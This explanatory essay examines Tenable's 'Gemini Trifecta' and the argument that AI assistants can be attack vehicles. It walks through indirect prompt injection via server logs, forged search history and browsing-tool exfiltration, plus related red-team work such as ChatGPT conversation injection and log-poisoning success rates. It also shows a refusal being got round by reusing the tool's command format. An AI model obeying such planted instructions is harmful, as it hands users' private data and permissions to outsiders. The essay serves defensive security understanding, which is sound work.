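# Liv Matan's argument that AI assistants can be attack vehicles, not just targets

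## What does it mean to call an AI assistant an attack vehicle?

In September 2025 the security company Tenable published three vulnerabilities in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, all of which Google has since fixed. An AI assistant is a product that runs on a large language model and answers a user's requests, often with access to the user's data and other software. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) draws the general lesson that AI can become "the attack vehicle, not just the target". Liv Matan, the Tenable researcher behind the work, said in a press statement that security teams now face an era in which "the platform itself can become the attack vehicle" (reproduced in KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini*).

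Matan came to AI assistants from cloud security. At Ermetic, whose research team later became part of Tenable, he found a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a customer's application and run code on it, according to SC Media's *Cross-site forgery bug would facilitate remote code execution in Microsoft Azure services*. Tenable (2024) said that two of the three conference talks he was due to give in Las Vegas in August 2024 would deal with weaknesses that arise when one cloud service depends on another. His argument about assistants somewhat resembles that work, because both concern problems caused by how the parts of a system connect.

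An attack vehicle, in Tenable's sense, is an assistant that carries out an attacker's aims with the access its user gave it. The attacker uses it to get something of the user's, such as email, location or control of a cloud account. When the AI is only the target, the attacker wants something from the AI itself, such as its developer's hidden instructions or an answer that its rules forbid. An attacker has to subvert an assistant before using it, so a vehicle is normally a target first, and Tenable's "not just" allows for that. George Chalhoub of University College London similarly warned in Fortune (2025) that an AI agent can turn from a helpful tool into "a potential attack vector against the user".

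### How outside text reaches the model

When someone asks an assistant to summarize their unread email, the model receives much more than that short request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, lists what goes into the full prompt: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the user's request, and whatever data the assistant has retrieved.

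The modeled attack depends on the extra turn that retrieval takes. The user makes a harmless request, and the model answers with a tool call, which is a request for other software to act. Here, the call fetches the user's recent emails, which then enter the prompt for the next turn. One of them is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages. If the model follows that instruction, it writes a second tool call to forward the messages, and the surrounding system executes it.

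Shi and colleagues write the decisive turn as

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

where M is the model, x_user the user's request, d_priv the private data, x_adv the attacker's text and y the output. The attack succeeds if y contains the tool call the attacker wanted, correctly formatted and with d_priv inside it. The attacker controls only x_adv. They do not know the private data, and may have only a rough idea of the request, so they look for the text with the highest expected success rate across all the data and requests it might meet. This is why "vehicle" is a fair word. The attacker never has to see the private data beforehand, because the planted text can refer to it by description and the assistant, which does have access, fills it in.

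The weak point is the "combine" step. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a language model processes. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which tokens are trusted instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In David C's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

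Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the user types or pastes the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which the text is in material the assistant reads, such as a web page or a log, and the user never types it.

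Definitions of direct injection differ on who the attacker is. Tenable means a user who pastes in a prompt that somebody else crafted. Shi and colleagues mean a user who deliberately supplies malicious input, for instance to get around the model's safety rules (a jailbreak). A jailbreaker is not a victim, and nobody else uses the jailbreaker's access. Matan's claim is therefore mostly about indirect injection, where the user may simply have asked for a summary.

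### The argument in order

Neither the blog post nor the press statement sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI assistants are useful because they pull in context from many sources.
2. People other than the user can write to some of those sources.
3. The language model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
4. The assistant holds the user's private data and can act with the user's permissions.
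5. So anyone who can write to one of those sources can borrow the user's access.

In a statement carried by KBI.Media, Matan said that Gemini "draws its strength from pulling context across logs, searches, and browsing", and that this strength becomes a liability once attackers poison those inputs. Tenable found that a stranger with no login could leave text in the logs of a public-facing Google Cloud service, and it warned that any other source where outsiders can plant text could cause the same problem.

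Tenable gave two different explanations for the failure to separate instructions from data. In its blog post, the company traced one of the flaws, in the feature that personalizes answers from search history, to the model's inability to tell the user's own queries from planted ones. In its press release, it blamed Gemini's integrations, the connections between the model and the services around it, for failing to distinguish safe input from an attacker's. If the fault lies in language models as such, the lesson applies to any assistant that runs on one. But if it lies in the integrations, better engineering could make the premise false, and the lesson might not apply far beyond Gemini in 2025.

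Other sources favor the broader reading. Shi and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Gemini, write that current models "do not perfectly distinguish" between instructions and data. They also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, which suggests that the weakness is linked to the ability that makes an assistant useful. David C goes further and argues that models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt.

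Researchers can measure how far a model falls short of separating instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building this separation into a model's architecture, uses a test set of 9,160 pairs, each consisting of an instruction and some data for it to work on. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction, called a probe, sometimes into the instruction and sometimes into the data, and compare the outputs. A model scores high if it carries out the probes in the instructions but not those in the data. On this measure, separation is a matter of degree, and the argument requires only that it be imperfect.

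A model that resists planted instructions imperfectly may still resist most of them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But it also reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was disguised as routine correspondence about staff records and worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. An attacker can usually send more than one email, so a model that resists most planted instructions still satisfies the premise.

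Tenable describes the assistant's access only through specific examples. Gemini kept saved information about its users and knew their location, and Gemini Cloud Assist, the version for Google's cloud customers, had permission to query a customer's inventory of cloud resources. A general claim about assistants' access has to be inferred from these examples, but it is hardly controversial. OpenAI says its own browser agent can take many of the actions its user can, and lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files among the possible results of an attack.

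The conclusion is also a reconstruction, because Tenable supplies the label and the three cases but doesn't spell out the inference. David C comes closest to stating it, arguing that when a system makes tool calls based on a model's output, prompt injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker those tools directly. Security engineers already used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges coerces into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

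The five steps establish that the assistant reads outsiders' text and that it holds private data, but not that it does both in the same session. A cautious designer could have it read web pages in one isolated session and email in another. Willison makes the combination explicit. He says the danger arises when a single agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Tenable uses "trifecta" for something else, a set of three vulnerabilities. Willison's condition covers only theft. An argument about borrowed access covers more kinds of harm, such as a planted instruction to delete files, which needs no channel back to the attacker.

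### Ways in and ways out

Matan and Tenable also hold that integration increases the risk because each new connection widens the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. Tenable treats every input channel as a possible way in and every output mechanism as a possible route for exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. OpenAI similarly describes a "source" through which an attacker can influence the system and a "sink" where a capability becomes dangerous, and points out that the attacker needs both.

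An attack needs both an input that outsiders can write to and an outlet through which data can leave, and each input can pair with each outlet. Suppose an assistant reads three such inputs: incoming email, web pages and shared documents. Data could leave when it sends email or fetches a web address, since the address itself may carry data to whoever runs the site. These three inputs and two outlets give at most 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Letting the assistant read calendar invitations as well would add up to two routes, for a maximum of eight. Removing its ability to fetch web addresses would instead cut the original six routes to three. In general, m inputs and n outlets give at most m × n routes, so a new input adds up to n and closing an outlet removes up to m.

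Six is the maximum number of routes, and some may not work. The product may prevent text on a web page from triggering an email, the model may refuse, or a pairing may never occur in the same task. The routes also differ in severity. Tenable considered logs the most serious source it found because an attacker could write to them without an account.

Still, the arithmetic fits what vendors do. Willison has collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products and observes that vendors usually respond by closing the way out. This makes sense because the ways in are hard even to list. OpenAI says its browser agent may meet hostile instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. The ways out are easier to count as long as one company builds all the tools. Once users combine tools from different makers, Willison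 warns, the ways out also become almost limitless, and no single vendor can close them.

It is hard to know which sources only the user can write to, so "every input" is less of an exaggeration than it may sound, even though an attacker gains nothing from those sources. A person's search history looks like their own record, but one of the three Gemini flaws relied on a malicious website adding searches to it.

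### Two claims it is easily confused with

An AI assistant used as an attack vehicle belongs to the victim, and the attacker contributes only some text. News about AI and cybercrime often concerns criminals who instead use their own AI to plan attacks or write malicious code, in which case the victim need not use AI at all. For example, CyberWire's *Research Saturday*, a security podcast, covered malware that was apparently written with a language model and seemed to be looking for software developers' credentials. A provider can shut down a criminal's account, but shutting down the account of someone whose assistant has read a poisoned email would punish the victim. A single attack can involve both uses of AI, since an attacker may use one model to write the text that subverts another. Shi and colleagues do this for defensive purposes, running automated attacks against successive versions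 of Gemini.

Matan's claim is also separate from the worry that an AI might do harm without an attacker. Bing Chat, Microsoft's early search assistant, produced unsettling replies soon after its launch, and Greshake and colleagues note that no adversarial prompts had provoked them. Shi and colleagues use a battery to explain the difference between safety and security. How often it fails in normal use is a safety question, and how easily an enemy can make it fail remotely is a security question. Prompt injection is a security problem. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes it to a third party, "not the user nor the AI".

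The claim that an AI assistant can be an attack vehicle does not depend on the model having bad aims. Shi and colleagues argue that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions because they look legitimate to it. They also allow for a worst case in which the model itself is the adversary because its goals have diverged from the user's. Such an assistant would be dangerous, but "vehicle" would be the wrong word because no outsider would be steering it.

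## What did the three attacks on Gemini demonstrate?

Tenable's evidence for the "attack vehicle" label comes from three tests its researchers ran on mock victims. In the tests of log summaries and search personalization, text that an outsider could plant reached Gemini and steered it, but the attacker gained nothing unless the user clicked a link. In the test of the browsing tool, Gemini sent private data to the researchers' server without a click, but the researchers seem to have typed the instruction themselves. Tenable's write-up does not describe a single test in which planted text led to stolen data without the user's help.

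### Instructions in a server log

Gemini Cloud Assist can explain log entries to the people who run a company's systems on Google's cloud. A log is a server's record of events, including the web requests it receives. Each request has a field called the User-Agent that identifies the visitor's browser. The sender can put any text in this field, and the server records it, so a stranger without an account can write to the log.

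Tenable's researchers noticed that Cloud Assist worked from the raw log text. They sent a web request to a mock victim's Cloud Function (a small program that Google hosts for a customer) and put instructions for Gemini in the User-Agent field. They added punctuation that closed the field early, so that Gemini would read what followed as something other than log content. Then, acting as the victim, they asked Gemini about the log. Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link (a link to a fake page that collects passwords).

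The punctuation closed a field early, which is an old trick against software that mixes commands with data, and programmers have standard ways to stop it. The test therefore exploited an ordinary flaw in how Google passed log entries to the model, as well as the model's tendency to follow instructions in those entries. Tenable does not report whether the same instructions would have worked without the punctuation.

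The victim first had to press the button that explains a log entry, or ask a question that made Gemini read the logs, such as why an app was failing for some users. The victim then had to follow the link and enter a password. Tenable notes in its advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), that the planted text stayed hidden unless the victim expanded a section called "Additional prompt details".

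In Tenable's video, the attacker gets the victim's credentials only because the victim hands them over. Gemini itself sent nothing out in this test. The attacker relied mostly on Gemini's credibility, since an administrator has good reason to trust a summary inside Google's own console. The attacker made little use of Gemini's access to the customer's account, so the result is weaker than the term "attack vehicle" suggests.

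Tenable also projected a stronger version of the attack, in which an attacker tells Gemini to list the customer's public assets, or to look for mistakes in its access permissions, and then to build a link containing the answers. Tenable wrote only that this "should be possible", because Gemini has permission to query those assets, and it reports no test. Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance* states that the button sends Gemini only the text of the log entry, and that the response includes no context from the customer's other resources. If that was already true in December 2024, when Tenable reported the flaw, the projected attack would probably have failed through the button. It might still have worked through a chat question, where Cloud Assist finds the logs itself.

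The claim about scale is also a projection, though a safer one. Tenable tested a Cloud Function and named nine other Google Cloud services whose logs outsiders could write to in the same way. It added that an attacker could "spray" instructions across every public-facing service instead of picking a target. That would take little effort, but each attempt would still depend on someone asking Gemini about the right log entry.

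Tenable had shown only that the planted text could produce a phishing link, but some press coverage did not distinguish this result from the projected ones. SiliconANGLE's *'Gemini Trifecta' vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) listed phishing links and queries of sensitive cloud assets together as things the text could trigger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* included escalated access among the possible results.

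Matan presented the log attack at fwd:cloudsec, a cloud security conference, on July 1, 2025. In the abstract for *Read Between The Logs*, Matan (2025) warned that one wrong click could expose a defender to phishing "or worse", by which he meant the theft of data about cloud resources. He had also looked at Azure Copilot, a similar Microsoft service, and found that it did "not yet seem to be mature enough to be susceptible". This fits his view that the risk grows with what an assistant can do, but his evidence for the log attack therefore comes from a single product.

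### Instructions in a search history

The second flaw was in a feature that tailors Gemini's answers to the user's past Google searches. Google announced such a feature as an experiment on March 13, 2025, in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025). Tenable reported the flaw 22 days later, and its description of the feature matches Google's.

The attack began when the victim visited a web page that the attacker controlled. Code on the page started sending the victim's browser to a Google search, waited just long enough for Google to record the search, and then stopped the browser from leaving the page. By repeating this, the page could add several searches the victim had never made. The researchers could not do this from a hidden frame inside the page, because Google seemed to record a search only when the whole tab began to load it.

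Gemini would not process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers split their instructions across several planted searches. The combined instructions were to answer a greeting with a link whose address contained the user's saved information. The researchers also added many copies of these searches to the user's history. Tenable says this made the attack "much more reliable" against people who search a lot, but gives no figures.

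Later, when the victim opened a chat and typed the greeting, Gemini produced the link with the private data in it. If the victim clicked, the data went to the attacker's server as part of the web address. According to Tenable, Google had by then restricted links in Gemini's replies, but a clickable link still appeared in this test.

In the search personalization attack, Gemini did use access its user had given it. This attack is therefore a better example of an assistant as an attack vehicle than the log summaries, even though the last step was the victim's click.

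The conditions were narrow, however. Users had to choose the personalization option from a menu, give Gemini permission to read their search history, and have Google's activity records switched on. Citron said the feature was not available to under-18s, to Google's business and education accounts, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google also said that Gemini would consult the history only when it would help with the answer. That safeguard seems to have done little, since Gemini followed the planted instructions in response to a greeting, which hardly needs a search history.

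### Instructions to the browsing tool

Gemini's browsing tool fetches live web pages so the model can summarize them. Tenable's researchers wanted to know whether Gemini would put a user's private information in the web address it fetched.

The researchers first told Gemini fairly plainly to send the user's saved information and visit an outside site. Gemini flagged the request as odd and possibly malicious, and refused. But its "Show thinking" feature, which displays the model's working, revealed the form of the internal command Gemini uses to browse. The researchers rewrote their request in that form. They told Gemini to note the saved information and then summarize a page on their server, with a placeholder in the address for that information. Gemini filled in the placeholder and fetched the page. The researchers' server recorded the request, which contained their mock victim's data.

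Of the three tests, this one has the most direct evidence of theft. Tenable's advisory *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini did not ask the user to confirm and that the tool did not sufficiently check where the request was going. Google's restrictions on links and images in Gemini's replies made no difference, because the data never had to appear in a reply. The test also suggests that the earlier refusal depended heavily on wording. An attacker could experiment on their own account to find wording that works, then use it against other people.

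The test did not show how an attacker could get the prompt into Gemini. The researchers probably typed it directly. Tenable's advisory gives an example prompt but mentions no web page, email or log that contained it. In its blog post, Tenable describes creating "a test prompt" and watching how Gemini processed it, and counts only the log and search flaws as ways of getting instructions in. This account conflicts with The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025), which calls this an indirect prompt injection flaw.

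This matters because a model may follow instructions from its user more readily than instructions from a web page, as it should, so success with a typed instruction does not prove that a planted one would have worked. Still, Google paid Tenable a bounty for the finding, and according to Tenable the fix specifically targets indirect injections, so Google presumably thought a planted version was a realistic danger.

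Tenable claims that the browsing flaw, combined with a successful injection, gave it "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration". The obvious way to combine them was to plant the browsing command in a victim's search history, which would have removed the need for a click, but Tenable does not describe trying this. It might have failed, since Gemini rejected some characters in searches and the personalization model may not have been able to browse.

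### What the fixes closed, and when

Tenable lists its exchanges with Google in the advisories for the three flaws, including Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*. The main dates are these:

| Flaw | Tenable's risk rating | Reported to Google | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | Medium | December 19, 2024 | March 5, 2025 | 76 days |
| Search personalization | Medium | April 4, 2025 | By July 25, 2025 | Up to 112 days |
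| Browsing tool | High | April 16, 2025 | June 18, 2025 | 63 days |

The search flaw took the longest to fix. On July 1, Google asked Tenable to delay publication by 48 hours, and ten days later it asked for another two weeks because it was still working on the problem. Tenable had already published advisories on two of the three flaws when it introduced the name "Gemini Trifecta" on September 30, covering the log flaw in March and the search flaw in July.

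The dates also show that no attacker could have used all three flaws together. Google said it had fixed the log flaw eight days before it announced search personalization. The search and browsing flaws overlapped for at least the nine weeks between Tenable's report of the browsing flaw and Google's fix.

Google now shows links in log summaries as plain text instead of making them clickable. This closes one route for getting data out, and would hamper the projected theft of asset data, which also relied on a link. But outsiders can still write to the logs, and nothing in Tenable's account suggests that Gemini stopped reading what they write. A planted message could still give an administrator bad advice without using a link.

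For search personalization, Google closed this route by withdrawing the vulnerable model, so planted searches no longer reached a model that would follow them. Tenable mentions no change that would stop a website from adding searches to a visitor's history. Any later feature that reads the history would therefore have to handle the same planted text. Tenable says Google is continuing to harden related features and that some of Google's broader defenses also help.

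For the browsing tool, Tenable reports that Google "now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections". This fix also blocks a route for data to leave, but only during indirect prompt injections. Google therefore has to either recognize when an instruction came from outside or block risky requests whenever outside text is present. Tenable does not say which method Google chose. Tenable's researchers confirmed on June 19 that their attack no longer worked.

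Google blocked two ways to get data out of Gemini and one way to get malicious instructions in. This roughly matches the pattern Willison describes among vendors. Each fix applied to only one feature.

### Phishing emails and "millions"

Tenable made larger claims in its press release, reproduced by KBI.Media, than in its technical write-ups. It said that attackers "didn't need direct access, malware, or even phishing emails to succeed". This is literally true of the log attack, which started with a web request. But that attack still ended with a phishing link, which appeared in Gemini's summary instead of in an email.

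The claim is harder to defend for the search attack. The attacker had to get the victim onto a malicious website, and an obvious way to do that is a link in an email, although an advertisement or a search result could also work. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* repeats Tenable's view that the attacks needed "little to no social engineering", meaning deception of the user. But it also says that the attacker would have needed to convince the user to visit the site, and that the data left when the victim clicked a link.

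Tenable claimed in its headline that the flaws could have let hackers steal data "from millions". Neither the press release nor the blog post gives a count or calculation to support this. Cloud Assist is a tool for people who manage cloud systems, and search personalization was an optional experiment that Google did not offer in most of Europe. The figure is most plausible for the browsing tool, which Tenable describes as a general feature of Gemini, but Tenable did not show how an attacker would get in to exploit that flaw. "Millions" is best read as a guess at how many people used an affected product, since an attacker would have had to get each of them through the steps above.

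### Whether anyone came to harm

Tenable, The Hacker News and SecurityWeek do not report that any criminal used these flaws. Tenable's press release describes their possible impact "if exploited before remediation". Quiet attacks can escape notice, so the lack of reports does not prove that nobody tried. Tenable also gives no success rates, so it is hard to estimate how a real campaign would have gone. Google did consider the three attacks real enough to pay a bounty for each.

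One public database nevertheless treats the Trifecta as a case of actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks*, is labeled "AI incident" and has an AI-generated explanation containing the words "the harm has occurred".

An automated process assigns the label, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models classify each news article as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and the most common classification becomes the label for the whole event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

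The model classified ten of the eleven articles in the OECD entry as incidents, but its explanations undercut that result. It classified two of the ten this way even though, according to its own explanations, nobody had reported any actual theft or exploitation. For another, it counted Tenable's own tests as possible evidence of harm. Two more are British regional news stories about a "red alert" over an AI scam, and they seem to concern a different attack, in which hidden text in an email misleads Gemini. Google had seen no criminals use that method successfully either, according to GB News' *Warning issued to all 1.8 billion Gmail users over new AI-powered scams*. The model classified only a report by SC Media as a "hazard", on the grounds that the harms were potential.

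That answer fits Tenable's account better than the other ten. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm.

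## Was the idea new, and what has happened since?

Matan's central idea is decades older than AI assistants, and security researchers had applied it to them by 2023. The Gemini Trifecta added two unusual places to plant text, and evidence that a commercial assistant's browsing tool could leak data even after its maker had restricted links and images. Later researchers have produced stronger evidence for the argument than Tenable had in September 2025, but there is much less evidence of criminals using such attacks.

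### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company let its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

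Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them apart. He also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. Matan similarly says that a program that summarizes logs can do much more damage once someone connects it to a customer's cloud account.

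The comparison is limited because the outsider in a prompt injection attack supplies the instruction itself. Hardy's user supplied only a file name, and the compiler used it exactly as its programmers intended. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler could then use one permission for its statistics and another for the user's output. This works because a compiler's programmers know which step writes the statistics and which writes the output, whereas a language model would first have to work out whose instruction it was following.

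### The 2023 paper

Greshake and colleagues made the general case about AI assistants more than two years before the Trifecta. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a language model, processing that text is like running a stranger's code. An attacker could then control the model remotely, without access to it.

They tested this on three kinds of system. The first was a mock chat application they built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools for searching, fetching web addresses, handling email and storing notes. All of its tools returned prepared content, so it never accessed a real website. The second was Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser. For this test, they hid instructions in the code of web pages stored on their own computers. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They put the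 instructions for it in a comment inside a software package.

Their list of possible harms is broader than Tenable's, which concentrates on data theft and phishing:

| Type of harm | What the researchers tried | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coaxing the user into giving their real name, then putting it in a link | Bing Chat, mock application |
| Fraud | Promising a free gift card to get the user's account details | Bing Chat |
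| Malware | Recommending harmful links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Emailing the planted instructions to the user's contacts | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Fetching fresh orders from an attacker's server, or saving them in memory for a later session | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Influencing suggested code | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, or hiding a newspaper's articles | Bing Chat |
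| Loss of service | Running slow background tasks or corrupting searches | Bing Chat |

In the information-gathering test, the planted text told Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not say how. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and job, and learned that the user was a journalist. Once it had the user's name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" with a personal code made by scrambling the letters of the name.

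These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. Greshake and colleagues left measuring success rates to later work, because the result of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and whether the user believes the answers. They did report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The code-completion attack was much weaker, especially in larger programs. The researchers also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product closest to their mock email assistant, so they produced their most alarming results, such as the self-spreading email, in software they had written themselves.

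### What the Trifecta added

Most of Matan's argument is already in the 2023 paper. Greshake and colleagues described models as "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems around them and expected the risk to grow with autonomy. Matan warned that attackers could manipulate AI platforms "in ways users never see", in a statement carried by CIO World Asia's *Tenable discloses AI deficiencies in Google Gemini that could have enabled hackers* (2025). Greshake and colleagues had already written that nobody could rely on users to watch every step an application takes.

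The search history attack has a less exact precedent. In the mock application, a planted instruction could survive in the assistant's stored notes and take effect in a later session. Tenable's planted searches also took effect in a later chat, but a website put them there through the victim's browser, so the assistant did not have to read anything hostile beforehand. Thacker (2023), in *PIPE*, a guide to prompt injection for engineers, had listed "users' queries in the app" among the inputs that could carry an attack, but he did not describe a website forging them.

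Data theft through a tool was not a new idea. Greshake and colleagues had pointed out that a model could send information to an attacker by fetching a web address. But in 2023 there were easier ways to steal data, because assistants would readily display links and images that led to an attacker's server. By the time of Tenable's tests, Google was filtering these. Tenable tested whether a tool call would get around filters that inspected only the visible reply, and it did, at least for an instruction that the researchers seem to have typed themselves.

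Other researchers were finding similar gaps. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collected disclosures from August 2025, the month before Tenable's post. In one, an attacker could use planted instructions to make Jules, Google's coding agent, leak private data through its tool for viewing websites. In another, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user to approve most commands but ran a few harmless-looking ones without asking, including commands that look up a website's network address. An attacker could hide stolen data in the address being looked up. Tenable was probably working independently, since it had reported the Gemini browsing flaw to Google in April, but it was not the first to publish on data theft through a browsing tool.

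### Is log injection a new attack class?

Tenable's largest claim to novelty was about logs. It said the Cloud Assist flaw represented "a new attack class in the cloud and in general". In the abstract for his July 2025 talk, Matan had claimed only a new class "in the cloud".

Thacker had already warned of the danger in 2023, when he included application error logs in a list of outside inputs, but he did not demonstrate an attack. Attackers had also used logs to carry hostile text to other kinds of software. In the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, they sent servers a short string, often in the same User-Agent field that Tenable used. When a widely used logging program recorded the string, it fetched and ran the attackers' code.

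Tenable has a good claim to the first public demonstration against an AI assistant. Its advisory came out in March 2025. The closest competing work is Neaves (2025), *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, which appeared on September 5, 2025, two months after Matan's talk and 25 days before the Trifecta post.

Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, gave log extracts to three language models, which he does not name, and asked for summaries. In one extract, he used the User-Agent field to instruct the model to replace the attacker's network address with another and not to mention the change. In another, he put a similar instruction in the username of a failed login. In the third, he used a failed Windows login to make an attack appear to come from a payroll computer, which might send investigators to the wrong machine. All three models followed the planted instructions.

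Neaves's attacker wants to corrupt the evidence. Nothing leaves the company and nobody needs to click a link, so the attack can work even on an assistant that has no tools. It is closer to the "manipulated content" in the 2023 paper than to Tenable's account of borrowed access.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, supplied the success rates that Tenable and Neaves had not. They generated artificial security logs and added planted text to the malicious entries, 120 for each combination of attack, task and defense. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by 2026. Without any defenses, the results were:

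| Planted text | Malicious entries labeled harmless | Summaries that hid or played down the attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 0% | 7% |
| A false claim to be the security administrator | 68% | 49% |
| A fake end to the log, followed by a verdict of "benign" | 17% | 96% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row suggest that the model was not simply missing the attacks by itself. Tenable left open whether its instructions needed the punctuation that closed the log field early, and the 96% bears on that question. Against Pandey and Bhujang's model, attacks on summaries nearly always worked with a forged ending and rarely worked without one. Their attacker was trying to hide an intrusion, while Tenable's was trying to insert a phishing link, so the rate does not transfer directly to Gemini.

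Pandey and Bhujang call log injection a "distinct subclass" of indirect prompt injection. They argue that it differs from planting text in a web page because servers routinely record hostile traffic, so the attacker does not have to lure anyone to the text. The same request can carry both an intrusion and the instruction to overlook it. "Subclass" seems about right, since the model fails in the same way as in 2023 and Tenable found a new and unusually easy way to reach it. Karanjai (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, returned to Hardy's term and called the analysis of logs by language models "an inherent confused deputy vulnerability".

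By August 2026 researchers had also shown that planted logs could lead AI agents to take harmful actions, which Tenable had only projected. At the DEF CON security conference, the company Tenet presented an attack on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, services that companies use to run and monitor their software. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker plants error logs containing instructions to make harmful changes or run malware, then waits for a user to ask the agent to review and fix errors. This attack fits the term "attack vehicle" much better than a phishing link in a summary does, because the agent itself carries out the harmful step.

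### Two trifectas

The Gemini Trifecta is easy to confuse with the "lethal trifecta" that Willison had described three and a half months earlier. Tenable found three bugs that Google could fix one by one, whereas Willison described three conditions that come from a product's design (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out). A product can meet all three conditions without containing a bug in the usual sense, and fixing one bug may leave all three in place. Of Tenable's three Gemini tests, only the one on search personalization clearly met all three conditions.

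Willison had also been pointing to a pattern across companies. In June 2025 he wrote about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs had reported in January. He called it an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak was public before Tenable announced the Trifecta, and it is a better example of an attack that starts with planted text and ends with stolen data than any of the Gemini bugs.

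### From one model to another

Matan's next project was on ChatGPT. In *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, Moshe Bernstein and Matan of Tenable described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques. The most interesting one got around a barrier that OpenAI had built. ChatGPT used a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's stored memories, so a hostile page that took control of it could steal little.

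But SearchGPT's answer then became part of the conversation, and a hostile page could make SearchGPT include new instructions in it. On the next turn ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories, read those instructions as part of its own conversation and followed them. Tenable called this "conversation injection". The same technique could make ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory, so that it would keep leaking data in later chats.

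*HackedGPT* fills a gap in the Gemini evidence, because in one demonstration the researchers planted text in a blog comment and the user only had to ask for a summary. It also weakens the objection that a designer could simply keep untrusted pages and private data apart, because using a separate model for each protects the user only if the model that reads the pages cannot pass instructions to the other in its answers. OpenAI had fixed some of the problems when Tenable published, but several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, then ChatGPT's newest model.

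### Do criminals do this?

All the attacks above came from researchers. To see what other people are doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known forms of prompt injection. Many matches were harmless passages in research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining matches included pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, and some malicious text.

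The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, it would roughly triple in a year. But the growth rate doesn't show how large the threat is without the number of pages. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google said that behind these pages it had mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were too simple to be likely to work.

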